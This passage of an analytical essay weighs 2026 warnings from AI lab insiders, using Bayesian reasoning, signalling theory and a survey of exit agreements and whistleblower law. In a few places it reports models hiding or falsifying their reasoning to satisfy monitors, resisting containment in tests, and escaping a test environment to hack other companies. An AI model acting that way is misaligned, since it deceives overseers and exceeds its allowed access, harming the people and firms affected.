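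Still, the letter is evidence against the idea that only disgruntled former employees worry about losing control of AI. Many senior people with good jobs and strong reasons to keep them acknowledged the possibility by signing. The roughly 96% of staff at the three companies who did not sign are not necessarily opponents. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and some of the others may never have considered the question.

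### The Axios report of November 2026

Four months later, a more alarming story came from people who had stayed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safe to release. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

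Her sources also said that the most advanced models had become "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests", and that some hid their reasoning or wrote false versions of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Investigators could check these claims against test records, unlike a forecast of extinction.

The two companies employ about 16,000 people, according to the LinkedIn figures. If only 1% of them held these fears, a reporter would have 160 people to choose from, so readers can infer little from two dozen sources about how many employees "many" means. The number of sources matters more for the claims about tests, where a few honest witnesses would be enough and two dozen people would be less likely to share the same mistake. But some of the sources worked outside the companies and may have been repeating what friends inside had told them.

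The companies' replies support the story a little. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed a recent model's training to allow for more security. In these replies, neither spokesperson denied that the models are hard to control. A company can profit from a reputation for powerful technology, but it has less to gain from telling customers and investors that it may have to hold products back.

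### What people outside the companies expect

If insiders are alarmed because of what they see at work, we would expect outsiders to be less alarmed, at least until the same models reach the public. Outsiders do report less alarm in surveys, although differences in the questions explain part of the gap.

The 5% median for AI researchers comes from a 2023 survey of researchers across the field, 1,321 of whom answered that question. Their mean answer was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of the question, three with a median answer of 5% and one with a median of 10%.

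The most detailed recent forecasts come from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them between 19 May and 10 June 2026, shortly before the summer's hacking disclosures. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely they thought a catastrophe was in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, those figures rise to 5% and 10%.

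Hubinger's estimate is much higher than the median expert's. He thinks there is a more than 10% chance that every human will die by 2036, while the median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives a 10% chance of a far smaller catastrophe by 2100.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. An insider who warned only that AI would do serious damage would be telling most forecasters what they already expected.

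Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that University College London researchers asked some 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Only about 3% named a threat to human existence, far fewer than named misuse. This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a person can hold that estimate and worry more about something likelier. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which a researcher could also want without expecting extinction.

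Past accuracy does not settle whose estimates of extinction risk are best. In a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Even if one group had done better, accuracy on questions about the next three years may be weak evidence of accuracy about the rest of the century.

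### Does working at a lab distort judgement?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks it does. He believes Coxon is sincere and considers the personal attacks on him useless. But he describes people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, as working with "a religious energy" and says he and his friends elsewhere often find them out of touch. He argues that anyone who lives in that atmosphere will end up with a distorted picture of technical progress.

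Many insiders bet on modern AI early and have repeatedly been right about it, more often than Lambert was. He also thinks this success makes them too confident in their next forecast, that AI will soon improve itself so fast that nobody can keep control. He expects "lossy self-improvement" instead, in which AI speeds up research, but progress still has to wait for human decisions and computing resources, and the models remain weak at some kinds of reasoning. He considers complete human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

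Insiders know about models that Lambert cannot use, but this doesn't settle the argument about runaway self-improvement, since the companies have not seen that happen either. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Anyone judging by the public models alone would have underestimated what the companies had.

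A reader commenting on Lambert's essay thought the argument about self-improvement missed the point, because in July OpenAI's models had already escaped a test environment and hacked other companies without any runaway improvement. Lambert thinks the models were pursuing the task they had been given, and that researchers can solve such problems. The reader replied that following instructions is not very reassuring when some instructions will be mistaken or malicious.

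The staff letter offers a rough test of Lambert's claim about atmosphere. The signing rate at Anthropic was three times the rate at OpenAI. If employees signed mainly because of what they had seen, the rates should have been similar, since both companies had models at the frontier. OpenAI's might even have been higher, since its models had just escaped and broken into other companies' systems. Recruitment, company culture and the example of a chief executive who signed probably explain much of the difference, but they don't explain why 350 people at OpenAI also signed.

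Lambert's own evidence has a similar weakness. He cites friends who work elsewhere and agree with him but, like Anthropic's staff, they aren't a random sample. A shared atmosphere can also make people too calm. Someone who sees models misbehave every week may stop finding it remarkable.

### When several warnings count as one

If a company's culture shapes what its employees believe, a hundred of them agreeing is weaker evidence than a hundred strangers agreeing. We can calculate how much weaker from the restaurant example, in which six in ten former cooks warn people away from a dirty kitchen and two in ten warn people away from a clean one.

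Suppose two former cooks warn the diner separately. Each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the ratios of independent warnings multiply, so together they have a ratio of 9 and raise a prior of 10% to 50%. If the second cook merely repeats what the first told him, he would have given his warning whether the kitchen was dirty or clean. His warning then has a ratio of 1, and the diner should stay at the 25% reached after the first warning.

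Most real cases fall between these two. Suppose the second cook is equally likely to be copying the first or speaking from his own experience. After the first warning, the probability that he also warns her is 80% if the kitchen is dirty (half of 100% plus half of 60%) and 60% if it is clean (half of 100% plus half of 20%). His warning has a ratio of only 1.33, so an even chance of copying removes most of its value. It brings the total to 4 and the probability to 31%.

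Two people can also duplicate each other without copying. If both cooks base their warnings on one inspector's report, they can be honest and still be no more reliable than the inspector. Many of the AI warnings of 2026 have this problem, because they refer to the same public events. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and the staff letter followed a week later. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the incident shook even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who then said the industry might have to pace development. A reader who became more worried on 21 July has already counted that evidence and shouldn't count it again each time an employee brings it up.

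Some people also appear in more than one warning. Coxon signed the July letter six weeks before he resigned. Hubinger and Sutskever signed it too, as did Jan Leike, who left OpenAI with a warning in 2024 and now works at Anthropic. Mills quotes Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, on development becoming too fast to keep safe. A reader who adds up the famous resignations, the letter, the replies to Coxon and the November report will count some people two or three times.

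The replies to Coxon are stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Hubinger and Samuel Marks are two separate witnesses to whether senior staff at Anthropic fear extinction. Their agreement adds much less evidence about whether AI will escape human control, because they work at the same company, know the same people and have read many of the same arguments.

When counting warnings, whether the speakers coordinated their publicity matters less than whether they relied on the same evidence. Lambert suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups about his resignation beforehand and asked them to spread the word, and he notes that Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. He calls this opportunistic coordination, not a political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected the result. If he is right, the timing of the two warnings does not suggest that something had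 just happened inside the companies. But planning to publish together does not make either speaker's opinion less his own if he had formed it before the planning began.

When people give numerical estimates, a formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of having many of them. Suppose n people each estimate a probability, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If everyone's errors are about the same size, the average of the n estimates is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand estimates are worth about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two, and adding another thousand makes almost no difference.

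*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is an extreme case. It reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts gave. It would be a mistake to count these as 241 separate opinions, because developers train their models on much of the same text, and the close agreement probably reflects what people have written about AI risk.

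Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree are prone to different errors. Lab employees may exaggerate the danger because of the people around them. Superforecasters may underrate it because they rely on the past, which has no comparable event. If both groups gave similarly high estimates of the chance of extinction, that would be stronger evidence than another thousand signatures from Anthropic. Their estimates have not converged so far, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panel experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's overall impact in the nine months to spring 2026.

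### Cascades

Everyone in a group can end up copying others even when they are all reasonable. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose people must say, one after another, whether a danger is real. Each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is, has one private clue that is right two times in three, and has heard all the earlier answers. Anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced follows her own clue.

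If the first two people say the danger is real, the third should agree with them even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after her, so from the third person on, you can't infer anyone's clue from their answer. Even if a hundred people say the danger is real, the only evidence behind their answers is the first two clues, which have a combined likelihood ratio of 4. If the danger is not real, a long line of people will settle on the wrong answer one time in five.

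Lichtenberg applies this idea to Coxon's resignation. He notes that something as arbitrary as the timing of an algorithm can start a cascade, which can make agreement look far wider than it is. He treats it as a close relative of the availability cascade. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a British MP had proposed a ban on out-of-control AI models. Neither politician had seen an unreleased model, so their reactions show how far the warning had spread but add no evidence that it is true.

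Many members of the public had not known that the debate existed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Once they had learned this, the next fifty posts on the subject contained little that was new to them.

The insiders' own statements fit the cascade story less well. Hubinger had signed the July letter before Coxon resigned, so he was not simply following others in September. The letter itself is harder to judge, because its website displayed the number of signatures and listed several companies' chief scientists near the top. Later signers could see who had already signed, and some may have signed because their bosses had.

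Silence can spread in the same way. If employees keep their worries to themselves because nobody else seems worried, each one makes the next more likely to stay quiet, and a company full of anxious people can look calm. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this kind of reason for signing the statement, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Some signatures that arrived after the first day may therefore have come from people who had long been worried and had only just learned that their colleagues were too.

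## Money, career and legal pressure on people who speak out

Worried employees also keep quiet because they can lose money, work and friends by speaking out, though other people gain all three. Economists have studied both situations, and their work suggests asking, of any warning, whether the person would have said the same thing if it were false.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on what the sender tells her. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender does best to give only a rough range that contains the truth.

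Suppose, for example, that danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and that a researcher knows the true level. The public wants to worry exactly as much as the facts justify, but he wants it to worry 10 points more. If people believed his exact figures, he would inflate them, so exact figures would stop being credible. Two messages can stay credible if he says "low" when the level is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The public then assumes a level of 65 when it hears "high", the middle of the range from 30 to 100, and 15 when it hears "low". If the true level is 30, he would like the public to assume 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he gains nothing by lying when the level is above or below 30.

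If a former employee wanted to add only 1 extra point of worry, his warnings could convey up to seven levels of alarm. If he wanted to add 25 or more, they would convey no information. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, speakers and listeners can share everything they know when their interests match, but nothing when their interests are directly opposed.

A warning can be worth hearing even if it was easy to make. A resignation thread takes an hour to write, but it is informative if its author wants readers to be roughly as worried as they should be. A warning from a campaigner who thinks more worry is always better is much less informative.

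In his 1973 work on the job market, Michael Spence explained how an act can be more convincing than words. Suppose employers cannot tell who is able, but will pay graduates an extra $100,000 over their careers. If a degree takes money and effort worth $60,000 for an able student and $150,000 for a weaker one, only able students will get one. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing. The signal works because people who lack the quality would have to give up more to send it.

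Giving up shares in order to speak helps distinguish people who believe their warnings from people who are pretending, partly because it hurts believers less than it appears to. Both lose the same amount of money, but somebody who expects a catastrophe within a few years has less use for savings and more use for the freedom to warn people.

Most warnings do the speaker some harm without ruining them. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that as speakers lose less by misreporting, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, where they lose nothing by it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it, at the other. A leaked test record is close to verifiable disclosure.

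### Sincere and right

A large sacrifice is good evidence that a speaker is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the speaker is right. Suppose 40% of researchers would fear some danger if it were real, 20% would fear it even if it were not, and everyone who feared it would warn the public. Suppose also that one in five of the others would give the same warning insincerely, for money or attention. A given researcher is then 52% likely to warn if the danger is real and 36% likely if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A warning raises the probability of the danger from a prior of 10% to 14%, and there is a 59% chance that the speaker is sincere.

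Now suppose the speaker gives up a fortune, which no pretender would do. We can then be sure he is sincere, but the likelihood ratio rises only to 2 and the probability of the danger to 18%. The remaining doubt is about his judgement, and no amount of money can remove it, because people have given up far more than shares for beliefs that contradict one another.

### What leavers stand to gain and lose

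One person can have conflicting incentives. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and advised his former colleagues to sell shares when they could, because he thought the leading AI companies were overvalued. According to *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), he held about $700,000 of OpenAI shares and could not sell them until some time after the company's stock market listing. He therefore stood to lose money if people believed him.

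But Ho had also just founded a company to sell training data to the same labs. He argued that AI models are still poor at research that requires judgement, and his first products are meant to help with that kind of research. He had a reason to make this argument whether or not it was true, although he may well have started the company because he believed it. We should therefore apply the test to each claim separately. Ho's retained shares make his remarks about valuations more credible, but not his remarks about what models lack.

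Unvested shares affect when people leave as well as what they say. Someone a few months from owning a large block of shares has a reason to wait, so a warning that follows a vesting date may describe something the speaker saw long before. Coxon, by contrast, left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

The State of AI notes that Coxon resigned a few weeks before Anthropic was expected to publish its share prospectus. Just before a share sale, employees who own shares have the most to lose from a warning that would frighten investors, but they also have a reason to give a warning that would impress them.

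Criticism of an old employer can also be useful to a new one. In 2024, Jan Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety and then joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for staff and customers. But joining Anthropic would also have been sensible if his criticism was right, so the move is weak evidence about his motive. His signature on the July 2026 staff letter is harder to explain by rivalry, because the letter applied to Anthropic too.

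Other former employees make a career of warning about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, according to Sizzltek's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, and his standing in that role depends partly on public interest in the dangers of AI. The incentive to warn is stronger after a first warning than before it, so an advocate's first statement is usually better evidence than later ones, unless those contain new facts.

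Public attention is a less predictable reward. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini, but Mrinank Sharma's letter seven months earlier had drawn a tiny fraction of that. Coxon could hardly have counted on becoming famous. People who resign now can see from his example that a public warning may bring fame, so we should be a little more suspicious of them.

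Lost friendships and references leave few records, because a manager who declines to recommend someone seldom writes down why. New York's labour law, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, forbids employers to retaliate against former employees in ways that would harm their "current or future employment".

Social pressure can also favour speaking. In a thread that simeon_c started on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, one commenter argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a company, should probably disqualify a person from leading work on AI safety. Among people who think like that, a leaver can lose friends and jobs by staying silent.

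### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of pay they had already earned. Its staff receive much of their pay as shares in the company, and usually assume that vested shares are theirs to keep. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested shares, which Piper wrote were "likely worth millions of dollars" (quoted in Futurism).

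Documents that Vox published the following week showed that departing employees had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their shares, but in at least two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI told him he could keep his shares but threatened to exclude him from tender offers, the occasional sales in which shareholders of a private company can sell their shares for cash.

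Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. TIME puts the shares he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he wrote in the LessWrong thread that they probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still wasn't entirely free to speak, because he remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

His refusal is about as costly a signal as anyone at an AI company has sent. It was strong evidence that he cared about being able to criticise OpenAI, but only weak evidence of something particular to reveal. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future, and added, "I’m not sure what I’d want to say yet". He also said that media attention scared him a bit, so fame is an unlikely motive.

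Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May 2024. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Documents published four days later cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' shares at risk. Altman had also signed the founding documents of the company that held the shares, and those documents gave it broad powers to take them back.

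OpenAI then reversed the policy. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It also released people from existing bans unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Sceptics pointed out that the company still decided who could sell in a tender offer. Its spokesperson replied that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but did not directly address whether critics could sell.

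Kokotajlo kept his shares, but his refusal is still as strong a signal because its strength depends on the loss he expected when he refused. Refusing the same terms after the reversal would have cost someone much less and been a much weaker signal.

In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the signatories' complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws were no help because the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

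### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also used secret agreements, though with less at stake. Habryka wrote in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed* that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise.

An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had never tied such promises to vested shares. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June 2024. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, and the company would not enforce it against people who raised concerns about safety.

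The co-founder also said that some of the agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a lie because the ones he had seen plainly imposed secrecy. A former employee who signed one when leaving in mid-2022 confirmed that such agreements existed but did not think Anthropic had behaved that badly. Another commenter pointed out that both clauses are common in severance letters, and that people who refuse to sign normally give up a few weeks' or months' extra salary rather than shares earned over years.

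One company pressed harder than the other, but secrecy at both made silence similarly hard for outsiders to interpret.

### What secret agreements do to silence

If outsiders don't know that leavers have signed away their right to criticise, they will find silence too reassuring. Suppose that 40% of leavers who were free to speak would speak out if the company were in serious trouble, and 10% would if it were not. One leaver's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 60% divided by 90%, or 0.67. If ten leavers decide independently and all stay silent, a 10% probability of trouble falls to about 0.2%.

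Now suppose that nine in ten of them have signed agreements that keep them quiet. Only 4% would speak if there were trouble and 1% if there were none, so each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.97. Ten silences lower the probability of trouble only from 10% to about 8%. Before May 2024, outsiders who knew nothing of OpenAI's contracts were in effect using the first calculation instead of this one.

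Non-disparagement agreements stop people who leave from criticising the company but not from praising it, so the public hears from those who are satisfied and not from the rest. A warm farewell message from someone who has signed one is therefore very weak evidence in the company's favour.

Some readers suspected such agreements before Vox reported on them. When a researcher posting as William_S announced, without giving a reason, that he had left OpenAI, one reader assumed he was under some form of non-disclosure agreement because he would otherwise have explained himself. That was a fair guess at the time, but readers who blame every silence on a contract will see a bad sign even when someone simply found a better job. It would help if people publicly listed the agreements they have signed and roughly what each one covers, as suggested in simeon_c's thread.

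### Is the alarm a form of marketing?

Some sceptics think AI companies warn of danger to sell their products by making them seem all-powerful (Fortune, 2026). Coxon expected this reaction and wrote that his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

Altman made the best-known version of the charge in April 2026, against Anthropic. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to a few organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* reports that Altman called this "fear-based marketing" on a podcast. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in few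 hands.

Anthropic could gain from fear of AI hacking. An organisation that feared a wave of attacks would want access to the best hacking model, and the company was approaching a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $800 billion. But Altman also had a reason to make the accusation, whether or not it was true, because OpenAI was preparing its own listing and courting Anthropic's frustrated customers.

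The charge of raising alarm for profit fits executives much better than people who have left. Executives get richer if alarm raises their company's value, but former employees do only if they still hold its shares. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did still hold OpenAI shares, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their value. It makes more sense to suspect leavers like him of wanting attention or a career in advocacy.

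OpenAI threatened to take away former employees' shares if they criticised it. This counts against the theory that alarm about AI is mainly marketing, because companies using alarm that way should want former employees to spread it. A defender of the theory can reply that the contracts banned attacks on the company, not awe at its technology, so a company might be happy for a leaver to call its models terrifyingly capable as long as he didn't also call its managers careless. But most of the well-known leavers have said both, and the criticism of managers is hard to explain as advertising.

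In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, was asking industry leaders to tone down the alarm, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. If alarm helped these companies, we would expect the people who manage their reputations to welcome it. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reports polls in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the use of AI, and only 22% of Generation Z said they were excited by it. It suggests that companies may regret their messaging when they have to win those people over as customers. After Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a bill would lower a company's valuation more than any frightening post could raise it.

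A supporter of the theory can answer that investors and large business customers matter more as an audience than the general public. Anthropic's revenue tripled to $30 billion in early 2026 while its chief executive was warning of an employment crisis. Axios attributes that growth to the company's coding tools, so the growth shows at most that the warnings didn't drive business customers away.

The most plausible version of the theory doesn't require anyone to lie. A company can hire people who sincerely fear its technology, let them say so, and benefit because their warnings make the technology seem powerful. If that is what happens, the employees' sincerity doesn't refute the theory. But the company would benefit whether or not the warnings were accurate, so the theory doesn't show that the employees are wrong.

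A reader can therefore give an executive's warning less weight than the same warning from someone with nothing to sell, but it still deserves some weight, as does any warning from a source biased towards alarm.

### What the law protects

The laws and proposals below differ in who may report a danger and to whom, but they do little to protect someone who posts a public warning.

| Law | Status | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
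|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Staff responsible for serious safety risks; any employee who reports a breach of the law | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the Act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers with power to act |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No special protection for employees | Not applicable | Not applicable |
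| New York's general labour law | In force | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers and security weaknesses | Supervisors, regulators and Congress |
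| European Union reporting channel | Open since November 2025 | People with a professional connection to an AI company | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office |

Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The cause must also be one that the Act lists: expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without real human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The Act doesn't cover a cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out, however large.

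Reports that do qualify receive substantial protection. *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) forbids contracts that would prevent them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and share reports with their directors every quarter.

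Legislators removed contractors from the Act's protection before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers. One critic told the San Francisco Public Press that the final text covered "only certain people" and certain kinds of threat. A researcher like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, might not count as someone responsible for safety risks. The Act also does not explicitly protect public statements, even those about imminent danger.

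New York's RAISE Act, as first proposed, would have protected whistleblowing employees, Whistleblower Network News reported, but the final version that the governor signed in March 2026 has no such protections, according to Davis Polk (2026). The state's general labour law partly fills the gap. It covers dangers that break no law, and it protects people who testify at a public body's hearing into them. But employees must usually tell a supervisor and give the company a chance to fix the problem before going to a public body.

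The federal bill would address the complaint in the Right to Warn letter. The Institute for Law & AI explains that it would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if they cannot point to a broken law. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, says the bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep disclosures hidden. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, six senators from both parties backed the bill when he introduced it, and 22 organisations later wrote in support. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were still urging members to strengthen it.

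In the European Union, the AI Office accepts anonymous reports, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Those rules can also cover public disclosure, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report or the public faces imminent danger. That goes further than SB 53, but the report still has to concern a breach, so the rules don't protect someone who warns only that the whole industry is moving too fast.

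### When speaking becomes cheaper

Better protection would make each warning a weaker signal, because people with less conviction would also speak. The public would still be better informed, because more of the people who had seen something alarming would say so.

Of the gagged leavers described earlier, 4% would speak if there were trouble and 1% if there were none, so a warning from one of them has a likelihood ratio of 4. But if ten of them left a company in serious trouble, there would be a two-in-three chance that none of them spoke, and their silence would slightly reassure outsiders.

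With good protection, perhaps 40% of leavers would speak if there were trouble. Suppose that 20% would speak even if there were none, because speaking was so easy. The ratio for one warning falls to 2, and the ratio for one silence falls to 0.75. Ten leavers from the troubled company would typically produce four warnings and six silences, multiplying the odds by 2⁴ × 0.75⁶, or about 2.8. The probability of trouble rises from 10% to 24%, although each warning counts for half as much as before.

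Legal protection may also change which warnings reach the public. If employees can safely take evidence of a breach to an attorney general, a larger share of the warnings they post online will be forecasts and judgements, which no regulator has to investigate. The public may never learn about these confidential reports, so an outsider who sees only vague warnings shouldn't conclude that nobody has reported anything more specific.

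## What vague wording does to a warning's weight

On 9 February 2026, his last day at Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X. Journalists widely quoted one sentence from it, "The world is in peril." He did not say what, if anything, he had seen at the company that made him think so. Anyone weighing a warning like this has to guess what the speaker meant and why he didn't say more.

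### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma reproduces the letter in full in *Why I Left Anthropic*, and most of it is friendly. He thanks his colleagues for their kindness, brilliance and willingness to make difficult decisions. He had joined two years earlier, after a PhD, and he lists what he worked on: why AI models flatter their users (sycophancy), defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. His final project was about how AI assistants could "distort our humanity".

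The peril he describes comes from many connected crises, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", and he thinks humanity's wisdom has to grow as fast as its power. He had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values, whether in himself, in wider society or at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to write, perhaps take a degree in poetry, and do more coaching and community work.

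Two of Sharma's footnotes matter more than the press coverage suggests. In one, he explains the crises by mentioning the term "poly-crisis" and recommending a book. His most quoted sentence therefore seems to rest on his reading and general view of the world, and many people who have never been inside an AI company could have written it. In the other, attached to the remark about pressures, he names two internal documents in which he had gone into more detail. He writes that he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevent it.

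Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for Sharma's work, but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Readers can check his job and published research, but not which pressures he meant, who applied them or whether anyone gave in. They also can't disprove his claim that the world is "in peril", because he gave no date, probability or description of what would count as peril.

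Journalists filled these gaps in different ways. CNN reported that Sharma hadn't said why he was leaving. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* gave the peril as his reason and counted the industry's sycophancy among the crises, although he mentioned sycophancy only as something he had studied. The Decoder understood him to suggest that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, but he hadn't said whether the pressures were getting worse. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, he left partly to write poetry. Someone who read only one of these reports would have formed an idea of his complaint, or of whether he had one, that came partly from the journalist.

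In fairness to Sharma, his letter was probably less vague to the colleagues he addressed it to, some of whom had presumably read the two documents. He says he didn't expect so many other people to take an interest.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week, over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said it would label the ads and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that Hitzig expected these promises not to last, because the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". Anyone can check in a year whether the labels are still there. Her claim that such advertising could manipulate people in ways nobody has the tools to understand is much harder to test.

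In September, Axios called the warnings from Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise". That description fits Sharma's letter better. Hubinger gave a probability and a time period, and also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which the company could disprove by producing a plan.

### Four explanations

A speaker may leave out the particulars for at least four reasons, and they have different consequences for how much the warning is worth.

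| Reason for the vagueness | What follows for the warning | Signs that this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker may not reveal secrets | The missing details are weak evidence either way | He names what he is withholding, and gives details to a regulator or under oath |
| The knowledge is hard to put into words | Its value depends on how good his judgement has been before | Patient questioning draws out examples, and colleagues noticed the same thing separately |
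| The speaker wants to be safe from refutation | He probably doubts that a precise version would hold up | He refuses to give dates or odds that no contract covers, and later reinterprets the warning to fit events |
| The speaker has nothing specific to tell | The warning is an opinion, which may still be a good one | He is no more specific in private or under oath |

Confidentiality affects what former employees publish. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes his experiences as a junior employee there in 2022 and 2023. He says the account leans towards emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them doesn't go against the spirit of the agreements he signed. If other leavers make the same choice, the public will mostly hear about how it feels to work at an AI company, even when there is plenty to tell about what happens there.

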